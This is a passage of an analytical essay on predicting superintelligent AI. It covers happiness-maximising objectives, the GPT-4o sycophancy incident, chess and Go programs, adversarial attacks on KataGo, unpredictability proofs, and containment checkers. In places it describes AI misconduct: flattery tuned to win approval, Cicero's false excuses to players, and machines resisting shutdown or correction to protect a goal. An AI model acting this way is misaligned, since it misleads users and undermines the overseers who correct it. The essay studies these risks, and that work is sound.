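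Each of Hibbard's repairs blocks the route he designed it for, so thinking ahead does help. But he found those routes by imagining them, and a superintelligence might find others. He also acknowledges that the equations are too large for any computer in this universe to solve exactly. A real machine would have to approximate them, and the approximations could contain gaps that the original equations don't have.

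### Choosing who will exist

A machine that plans over decades can't avoid affecting who is born. If it moves a factory, different people will meet and have children, and if it improves a fertility treatment, different children will be born. It therefore needs a way to compare worlds with different populations. Comparing them by average happiness gives strange answers even when nobody dies, nobody's brain is altered and every measurement is perfect.

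Eckersley points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that maximising average wellbeing leads to what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. According to this conclusion, it can be better to add a few people in torment to a happy population than to add many people who are almost as happy as those already there.

Suppose 100 people each have a happiness of 10, on a scale that now goes below zero. Adding one person at −50 lowers the average to 9.41 (950/101). Adding 10,000 people at 9 lowers it to 9.01 (91,000/10,100). If it had to choose between these additions, a machine maximising the average would add the tormented person. One person's suffering has little effect on an average taken over 101 people, but the 10,000 newcomers make up almost the whole population, so the average falls nearly to their level.

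Maximising total instead of average happiness would avoid this result, but it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. A thousand people with a happiness level of 10 have a total of 10,000. Two million people at 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 20,000, so the machine should prefer the larger population.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six consequences that most people would find unacceptable, and these are two of them. In his proof, one plausible principle requires population B to be better than A, another requires C to be better than B, and so on, until the last requires A to be better than the final population in the chain. No ranking can satisfy all of these principles, because the comparisons form a loop.

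Eckersley argues that letting the machine learn from people's choices, instead of giving it a formula, doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking, because people's choices contain the same conflicts. He recommends objectives that are openly uncertain, so that for some pairs of outcomes the machine treats neither as better. He proves that when conflicting comparisons form a loop, at least two of them must be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would form a chain that settled it.

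When a machine with an uncertain objective meets such a pair, it could do nothing, ask a person, or search for another option that is clearly better. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal, but anyone trying to predict the machine could at least expect it to stop at the hardest choices. The simple average always produces an answer, so a machine using it would have no reason to stop before choosing the person at −50.

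### Would a superintelligence notice the mistake?

Many people's first reaction to the idea of a machine keeping everyone in jars on a dopamine drip is that no intelligent machine would be so stupid. Loosemore (2014) developed this reaction into an argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely intelligent, so it would know that its reasoning can fail because some of its concepts are vague, its estimates can be wrong, and it sometimes has to stop a calculation early. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan conflicted violently with what they intended, that would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. To go ahead anyway, the machine would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and says that no coherent intelligence could hold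 it while knowing that it makes mistakes.

He also thought that the frightening scenarios assumed an odd kind of machine, one that reasons with explicit logical statements and has its goal written as one of them. Nobody had built a general intelligence like that. The existing general intelligences, about seven billion human beings, seemed to him to work by satisfying many weak constraints at once. A machine built this way would weigh "make people happy" against everything else it knew about people, including that they hate being drugged by force. He predicted that a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction in its own design and change the design to remove it.

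The usual reply is that a machine can understand an intention without having a motive to follow it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the machine may well understand that the electrodes are not what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. *AI risk* makes the same point about a spam filter that becomes superintelligent. The filter might understand perfectly that its makers didn't want it to reduce spam by killing everyone, and still have no motivation to respect that unwritten condition.

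This reply exposes a gap in Loosemore's argument. The machine believes, perhaps correctly, that the drip will raise the score, and it can also believe the programmers when they say they wanted something else. The two beliefs do not contradict each other, because the mistake was in choosing the score. A clever tax adviser is in a similar position. She knows what parliament intended by a law, perhaps better than the members who voted for it, and this helps her find the loophole.

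Loosemore's practical suggestion holds up better. The machine could contain code that checks its plans against what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine trying to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first.

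Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to have had different machines in mind. If the machine treats its programmers' approval as one more quantity to increase, Yudkowsky is right, and it could raise its score by altering their brains. If it must check with people before every action, then operating on someone without permission breaks that rule, however satisfied the patient is afterwards. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety people can get from an AI's motives will come from motives like this, which rule out certain actions rather than aim at long-term results. Nobody knows how to make sure that a superintelligence has them. But the reply to Loosemore shows only that an intelligent machine could ignore its makers' intentions, not that every intelligent machine would.

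### Language models and the missing formula

Both sides were writing before any language model could hold a conversation, and today's models do not neatly fit either side's description. A chatbot asked how a town could raise its residents' average happiness will probably suggest parks, clinics and ways to reduce loneliness, and it will not suggest killing the unhappiest residents. Training on a vast amount of human writing has made it fairly good at understanding what people usually mean, although Zvi found that even a model as capable as Astra can still struggle with this.

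Loosemore deserves some credit for saying that his preferred design had more in common with neural networks than with logical machines, since it was neural networks that came to handle ordinary language well. In 2012, Muehlhauser and a colleague had compared superintelligence to a genie that recognises only precise rules, which is a poor description of a system that can interpret a vague request full of spelling mistakes.

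Still, the reply to Loosemore depends on a possible difference between what a system understands and what it tends to do. A language model has no written formula like H that it consults before acting, and a user who types "maximise average human happiness" is only giving it a request to interpret. Training instead increases the rewards that developers assign through ratings and automatic checks. Those rewards shape a model's habits, though the model doesn't necessarily pursue them as a goal, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. A model can therefore understand what would help someone and still have learned to give the answer that tends to get a better rating.

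### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally came close to building a small version of the happiness machine. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

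The update combined several changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The developers wanted helpful answers but used approval as part of the measure, and the resulting model was better at winning approval.

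The model partly resembled the happiness machine. Telling a man that his poor business plan is brilliant may briefly please him and earn a thumbs-up, which is a mild form of raising the score by changing how a person feels instead of solving his problems. But the thumbs-up was only one of several rewards, nothing suggests that the model had a plan, and people could undo the damage. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. A superintelligence that expected such a change to lower its score would have a reason to resist it.

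OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and researchers had shown years earlier that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

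### Predicting the score and predicting the route

A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence was pursuing H, and that nobody could stop it, could be confident that H would go up. With a trained system, the forecaster would also need good evidence that it had learned to pursue H.

The machine's method is much harder to predict. People who have thought carefully about such machines have proposed microscopic mannequins, jars, a dopamine drip, electrodes and public executions. They offered these mostly as illustrations and didn't claim to know which one would happen. To choose between them, a forecaster would need to know how the makers had defined happiness, what the machine could do, and what resources each method would require. The machine might also find a method that nobody has proposed.

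Not knowing how the machine will raise average happiness matters more than not knowing a taxi driver's route, because every route ends at the same airport, while different methods can lead to different worlds. An average happiness of 10 could describe healthy people who love their lives or brains kept in jars. OpenAI had favourable user ratings for its model before the April 2025 launch, but it became clear only after a weekend of public use that the model was earning them by flattering users.

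## Chess and Go programs: unknown moves, expected wins

A chess win counts the same however the player gets it, so someone who can predict only the result still knows most of what matters. This is why people who think they can predict something about a superintelligence often start from board games. Anyone can also check a prediction about a game, and in Go the expected winner has sometimes lost.

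### Deep Blue's next move

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers had written the procedure it used to choose moves. It looked ahead through possible continuations, scored the resulting positions, and played the move with the best prospects. But the programmers could not predict which move it would choose, because it examined around 200 million positions a second.

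Studying the procedure harder would not have let the programmers predict every move Deep Blue made. A programmer who could always do that could have played the same moves herself against Kasparov, which would have made her as strong as Deep Blue. None of the programmers was anywhere near that strong, so none of them could always predict its next move.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, states the general rule, named after Vernor Vinge. When a task is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle only rules out predicting *every* move. Any beginner can predict that a grandmaster who has just lost a queen will take one back if she can. A spectator might even guess nine moves out of ten, but would still lose every game in the grandmaster's place if the moves they got wrong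 were bad enough.

A reader of the entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at the right move. That is true in principle, but a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of the machine's work. Engineers can instead run a second copy of the program. This works well if they already know the position, but they usually don't know which position will come up twenty moves later. Vinge's principle is therefore a limit on what people can foresee by their own thinking, although the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to have proved something more general.

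### The same guesses about a master and a random player

Suppose an observer who knows the rules of chess but plays badly watches two games that have reached the same position. Three moves look reasonable, and the observer can't tell which is best, so each gets a probability of one third. In one game a master will choose the move, and in the other a player will choose by rolling a die. The observer's guesses about the next move are the same in both games and will be right equally often, about one time in three. But the observer expects the master to win and the die-roller to lose.

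Suppose a game contains ten such positions, each with one sound move and two that lose. The die-roller has a (1/3)¹⁰ chance, or 1 in 59,049, of finding all ten sound moves. A master who finds each one 99 per cent of the time has a 0.99¹⁰ chance, or about 90 per cent. The observer doesn't know which move is sound in any of these positions, but knows that the master will usually play it.

That knowledge has two parts, the master's goal and her skill. If she is secretly letting her young son win, her skill will help her lose more reliably than the die-roller. And knowing that a player badly wants to win doesn't help much if the player learned the rules yesterday.

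An odd move from the die-roller is probably a blunder, so the observer can expect the game to end sooner, while an odd move from the master is a reason to think the move is better than it looks. This is Vingean uncertainty. According to Arbital, as a chess program gets stronger, people become surer that it will win and less sure what it will play next.

### Move 37

The best-known surprise of this kind came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in Seoul. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) presents the recollections of two DeepMind researchers, David Silver, who was in Seoul, and Marc Lanctot, who watched from the London office.

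AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Silver recalled that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players were so shocked that they thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the match to his colleagues in London, paused, then said he wouldn't expect to see the move in a human game. They spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

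AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits the pattern that Move 37 created in the middle of the board. It went on to win the match 4–1. But AlphaGo had played very few games against opponents of this class, so people watching the move in 2016 didn't yet have much of the evidence that would lead them to trust an odd move by a known master. They didn't know whether the move was brilliant or a blunder, and Lanctot remembers being uncertain how the game would unfold.

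The surprise also wore off. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself for 40 days. According to Silver, it discovered the standard corner sequences people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study its sequences and consider a shoulder hit on the fifth line a reasonable move.

### Why a board limits surprises

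A Go board has 361 points, and about 325 of them were still empty after 36 moves, so a list of possible moves made beforehand would have included Move 37. Nobody could list all the possible actions of a superintelligence that can send emails, hire people and design machines.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot work out in advance all the strategies it might use. The usual reason is that the agent is more intelligent than they are, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program worse than people overall can still surprise them by looking for solutions where they rarely look. This may explain many of the stories about surprising programs outside games.

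In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand, because it depends on facts they don't know. In Arbital's example, someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. They would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it when it condenses. Chess and Go have no hidden facts of this kind. An observer knows every rule and can play on to see what even an odd move does.

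Superior intelligence gives no advantage within the rules of a simple enough game. A person who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent. But a computer opponent is also a physical object that might act outside the game. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. This is far-fetched for a noughts-and-crosses program, but an agent that already has internet access and a bank account could skip the first two steps.

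Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances before they move, falls somewhere between Go and ordinary life. In 2022 Meta built a program called Cicero to play it, and generally kept the program's messages consistent with its real plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that when it was about to betray someone, it drafted honest messages, but a filter rejected them because sending them would have hurt its position, so it sent nothing. Afterwards, he said, it would often apologise for not seeing the other player's message in time, and people often believed it. The rule against announcing false plans didn't cover silence or false excuses.

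### Champion-beating programs that lost to amateurs

By 2022, a top Go program seemed almost certain to beat an amateur. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, had learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a search through thousands of possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but could not read the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

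The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then gave KataGo an extra rule about when it could pass, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

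*Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's summary of its work, describes how the attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the attacker captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

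This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers consider enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When they raised the number to 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker that beat KataGo was otherwise weak at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. KataGo can beat champions, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker, so nobody could predict all three results from a single ranking by strength.

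People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, was ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go playing AI*. He studied the attacker's games, then played without computer help against a leading KataGo program on a public Go server. *Human games*, the team's record of these matches, lists 14 wins out of 15. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a top human player almost certain to beat anyone.

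### Why KataGo lost, and whether anyone has fixed it

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals trained with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Players who try to win by playing well have little reason to build such strange positions.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned to judge whether a group of stones is safe by looking at small areas, which doesn't work for a large ring. The network is convolutional, a design best at picking out local patterns. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, therefore added transformer layers, which can relate any point on the board to any other. In tests on 24 games from the original attack, the attack's success rate fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent.

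But they tested an old attack, and a new one can be much more effective. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a strong program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against it, even when the program did fairly little search. After further training against this program, the attacker won 78 per cent, even though the program now searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers suspect that self-play is at fault, because a program that plays only itself may never explore positions that neither side would choose.

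Tseng and colleagues tested two other defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from ring positions set up by hand. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Both methods worked well against attacks that KataGo had trained on. The table shows how the defended programs did against newly trained attackers. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

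| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
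| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences in place, attacks took more computation to develop and, in some cases, succeeded less often. Tseng and colleagues think that enough training against enough different attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were still versions of the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside. These differences are minor to a human player, and an expert can explain to a novice how to defend against the ring. KataGo had trained on many examples without learning a general defence.

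### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, did better against KataGo than many experts had forecast. He won a three-game match 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had said that even one win would be a success, and some analysts thought that a human might need six stones.

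In the first game, much as Vinge's principle would suggest, KataGo surprised Shin and won. Its second move was an unusual approach to one of his corner stones. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin told reporters that the move might have been about a one-point mistake, but that it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless". By his account, then, the move helped KataGo even though it may have been slightly worse than the usual ones.

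Shin recovered, and in the deciding game his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent. He thought that KataGo's weakness was being too perfect, because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. He couldn't foresee its moves, but he had noticed a tendency that a player protecting a lead can exploit. Three games are too few to show who is stronger when the human has a two-stone head start, and Shin was not confident that he could win consistently. Before the match, he said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", meaning one without a head start.

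### What the argument needs for superintelligence

The chess argument applies to a superintelligence only if the forecaster knows what the system is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, and KataGo's training rewards it for winning. A system such as Claude may have learned a goal its makers didn't intend, as the agent that ran past the coin did. In that case, greater skill makes a mistaken forecast worse, because a more capable system would be more likely to achieve the unexpected goal.

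The forecaster also needs reason to think the system will stay competent in situations unlike those in its record. KataGo had an excellent record and a known goal, and it still lost. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a chess champion also depends on this, because taking control of the world would be new to any machine that tried it.

They could reply that KataGo is a narrow program, with no general reasoning to use when its trained judgement fails. It can't read an article about the ring attack and start watching for rings. A superintelligence is broadly competent by definition, so it should notice a danger that an amateur can see. This is a fair reply, but people would still have to find out whether a real system met the definition. In 2022, anyone judging KataGo by its results would have thought that it understood which stones were safe.

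KataGo's weakness also gives people little reason to expect that they could defeat a dangerous superintelligence the same way. The researchers could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and training the ring attacker took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one powerful graphics processor. A superintelligence might not let anyone practice that much against it.

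## Yampolskiy's proof that a smarter agent cannot be predicted

Vinge's principle concerns tasks that are too complicated for perfect play. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove something similar about superintelligence in general: nobody can precisely and consistently predict its specific actions, even if they know its terminal goals. The proof takes four steps in one paragraph.

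1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Yampolskiy qualifies his conclusion: "Unpredictability does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible." Unpredictability only limits how well such analysis can work, and he expects the limit to matter most when a very capable system enters a new domain.

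### What the proof leaves possible

Like Vinge's principle, the proof works only if the person in step 1 can predict every decision. A novice can foresee a grandmaster's checkmate in one move without being nearly as good at chess. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* makes this clearer in its subtitle, which refers to predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent.

Step 3 also fails for anyone who can run a second copy of the system, as engineers can with a chess program. A technician who ran a copy of a superintelligence could read its decision and make the same one without being superintelligent herself. She would have to keep the copy from doing harm, but that difficulty has nothing to do with her intelligence.

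Step 2 doesn't apply to many useful predictions. A hospital that uses an AI system to order drugs may want to know that the system will never order a lethal dose. Someone who could predict this still wouldn't know which drugs the system would order, so they couldn't do its job. The proof therefore doesn't rule out predictions of the form "it will not do X", which are often the ones that safety depends on.

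*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a later essay posted online, tries to strengthen the argument by replacing intelligence with the quality of an agent's model of the world. It argues that an agent with a worse model cannot accurately predict one with a better model. But a model that is worse overall can still be good enough to predict a particular decision. For example, a patient who knows far less medicine than her doctor can still predict that he will put her broken arm in a cast.

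Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a different argument, based on self-prediction. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before going through it. If people had a fairly simple procedure that could predict with certainty whether a superintelligence would do something dangerous, the superintelligence could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. That would contradict the assumption, so no such procedure exists.

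They admit that the assumption rests on intuition, and that the argument doesn't affect predictions that are merely probable. A person can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner, for example. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when the stakes are this high, a probable prediction needs a proven margin of error, and nobody knows how to provide one for systems that might become generally intelligent. This is a better reason for concern than the argument, because it doesn't depend on prediction being impossible.

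### A program that does harm only if another program stops

Other researchers have looked for limits on prediction in the theory of computation. Some programs stop and others run forever, and it is often hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture will stop only if there is one. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Computer scientists call this the halting problem, and they call a problem undecidable if no procedure can solve every case of it.

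Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used Turing's result to argue that nobody can build a checker that correctly tells, for every program, whether running it will harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then harms people if T stops. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

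The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is more than 100 lines long, which anyone can check by counting.

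To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program. Predicting the machine would then require predicting every program, which is impossible. They accept that approximate checkers are still possible, though their error rate can be very small but never zero. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war.

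### Programs that people can prove things about

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research institute in Cambridge, answered a few weeks later in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which objects that engineers want to know about a particular program, so they don't need a procedure that works for every program. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave like a calculator, but people still make reliable calculators. Yampolskiy agrees about the scope of the result, noting in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove it "only for arbitrary programs".

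People can prove something about a program even when they can't predict what it will do. Suppose a neural network chooses the dose for an insulin pump, and engineers add a line of code that replaces any dose above 10 units with 10. Nobody needs to understand the network to prove that no single dose will exceed 10 units. The proof would still hold if the network were a superintelligence, as long as it could influence the pump only by suggesting a dose.

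Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a general version of this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. A separate program, the judge, examines each output of an AI system and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. This works as long as the AI system always stops, because otherwise the judge might wait forever. A single run of a neural network always stops, since it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations.

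Engineers could in principle test such a network on every possible input, but no computer could finish the job, because even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 dots has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, or about 10⁷⁷. When developers put the network in a loop to make it an agent, it may never stop unless they limit the number of steps. Even if the judge approves each step, the steps may be unsafe together. For example, a pump that gives 10 units every minute would kill the patient without breaking the rule about single doses.

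The hardest part is writing the judge. "No more than 10 units" is easy to express in code, while "harm" is about as hard to define as happiness was for Hibbard. Alfonseca and colleagues make a stronger argument here than in their proof. They note that engineers have used formal verification, which proves properties of programs, for restricted tasks such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would take in information about the whole world. CSER also accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to foresee. Formal verification is hard in practice because nobody designed today's large neural networks to make such proofs easy, and nobody can state precisely what the most important proofs should show.

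People continue to draw stronger conclusions from undecidability. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues that misalignment is inevitable because no system of control can guarantee alignment. These are very different claims, since nobody can guarantee that a particular flight will land safely, and nearly all flights do. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) contains a more careful theorem, that every autonomous agent, as the paper defines the term, has *at least one* undecidable property, but that property may have nothing to do with safety.

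The newest version of the argument concerns machines that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, although the search may take impossibly long. He then proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every system whether the next modification will change its safety status. He concludes that people can certify that a system will stay safe only if it has stopped changing what it does.

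This goes further than the proof, which again concerns all systems at once. The insulin pump could replace its network with a better one every night and still never give a dose above 10 units, as long as no update could change the limit. Fixed limits like this do in a sense sacrifice generality, as Gumbau Mezquita says, but a ban on rewriting one line of code sacrifices much less than giving up learning altogether. He also acknowledges that his theorem does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

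### Irreducible systems with predictable features

Yampolskiy also appeals to computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states, so finding its state after a million steps requires working through all million. By contrast, if one bacterium and all its descendants divide every hour, the formula 2ⁿ gives the number after n hours directly.

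In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether someone who wants only approximate information can still find shortcuts. They studied very simple systems called cellular automata, each a row of black and white cells. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

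Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three of its cells were black. They found that the blocks follow a much simpler rule, in which a block is black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black before. A run of nine black blocks loses one block at each end every three steps and is gone after 15 steps. An observer can predict this without working out the individual cells around the run.

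Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, though some of these were still complex. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether the search needed more computing power. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible, but rule 110 is irreducible because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Yet the sequence white, black, white, black, white can never appear under rule 110 after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld rightly call this prediction trivial, but it says with certainty what a system that can run any program will not do. Alfonseca and colleagues thought that the ability to run any program made a superintelligence impossible to check.

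*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) argues more generally that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the strictest standards, such as perfect precision. Scientists rarely need those standards. The path of an air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the people who work there can rely on the room staying warm (*Prediction*, 2010).

It is uncertain whether anything like this will work for a superintelligence. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew the exact rule and could try different ways of grouping the cells, but nobody has a comparably simple rule for a large neural network. An intelligent agent might also change course in response to a forecast about it, which air molecules don't do. And a coarse prediction is only useful if it covers what people care about. For the happiness machine, a forecaster could predict the average but not whether anyone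 would be living in a jar.

### Vinge's wall and the replies to it

Vinge argued in 1993 that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable. His example was science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to write realistic stories about what technology might do. Yampolskiy quotes two replies that reject his claim.

Bostrom thought it fairly predictable that a superintelligence would colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economics might help predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that people could predict the future in more detail by working out the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, because that superintelligence could reshape the world to fit those values. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, called it ridiculous to claim that nobody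 could make useful predictions. He proposed starting with what the laws of physics rule out.

Nielsen's predictions, such as the one about the speed of light, are the safest of these, but they leave out most of what people want to know, such as whether a superintelligence will leave a town's water supply alone. Bostrom's forecast about space is bolder and depends on the superintelligence wanting something that more space would provide. His suggestion about values assumes that builders can pass their values on to a machine. Hibbard had to repair his formula repeatedly, which shows how hard that might be.

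### Three grounds for prediction

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later gave three ways people might predict what a superintelligence would do. They might know what goal its designers gave it, know which human mind it came from, or work out what almost any agent in its position would want. Each is less reliable for trained systems than for the machines he mostly had in mind.

Engineers can predict a machine's behavior from its design only if they can choose its goal and make sure the machine pursues it, as Deep Blue's programmers could. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the most promising current systems have no goal written into them in this way, since training adjusts them to reduce an error on examples and does not determine what they end up pursuing. They imagine a robot that people train to find a red square in a maze. Its makers know the training objective exactly, and the robot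 performs well, but it has learned to like red floors. When somebody gives it paint, it paints the ground red, which its makers did not predict.

Prediction by inheritance works best for a machine copied from a particular human brain, since it might keep that person's motives. Bostrom warned that even then the motives could change during copying or later improvement. A language model learns to predict the writing of millions of people, some of them kind and some cruel. It learns a lot about human motives this way, but it is much less clear which of them, if any, become its own. Reinforcement learning then changes the model further. So inheritance is a poor guide to what such a model will do with far more power than any human writer had.

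The remaining ground is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different terminal goals tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed several of these, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, suggested that a machine with the goal of proving the Riemann Hypothesis might take over the world's resources to build more computers.

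Instrumental convergence is the most useful ground for predicting trained systems, because a forecaster doesn't need to know the terminal goal. Yampolskiy relies on it himself near the end of his paper on unpredictability, where he writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. Bostrom claimed only that many agents would probably do so across a wide range of goals and situations.

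The modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Omohundro described tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them, and designers can try to counteract them. Russell and his colleagues showed that a machine that is unsure what its user wants can have a reason to let the user switch it off, because the user probably knows better. A goal with a natural end, such as making one cup of coffee before nine o'clock, also gives a machine less reason to acquire vast resources than an endless one does. The argument applies only to systems that plan towards results, whereas a trained system may act partly from habit.

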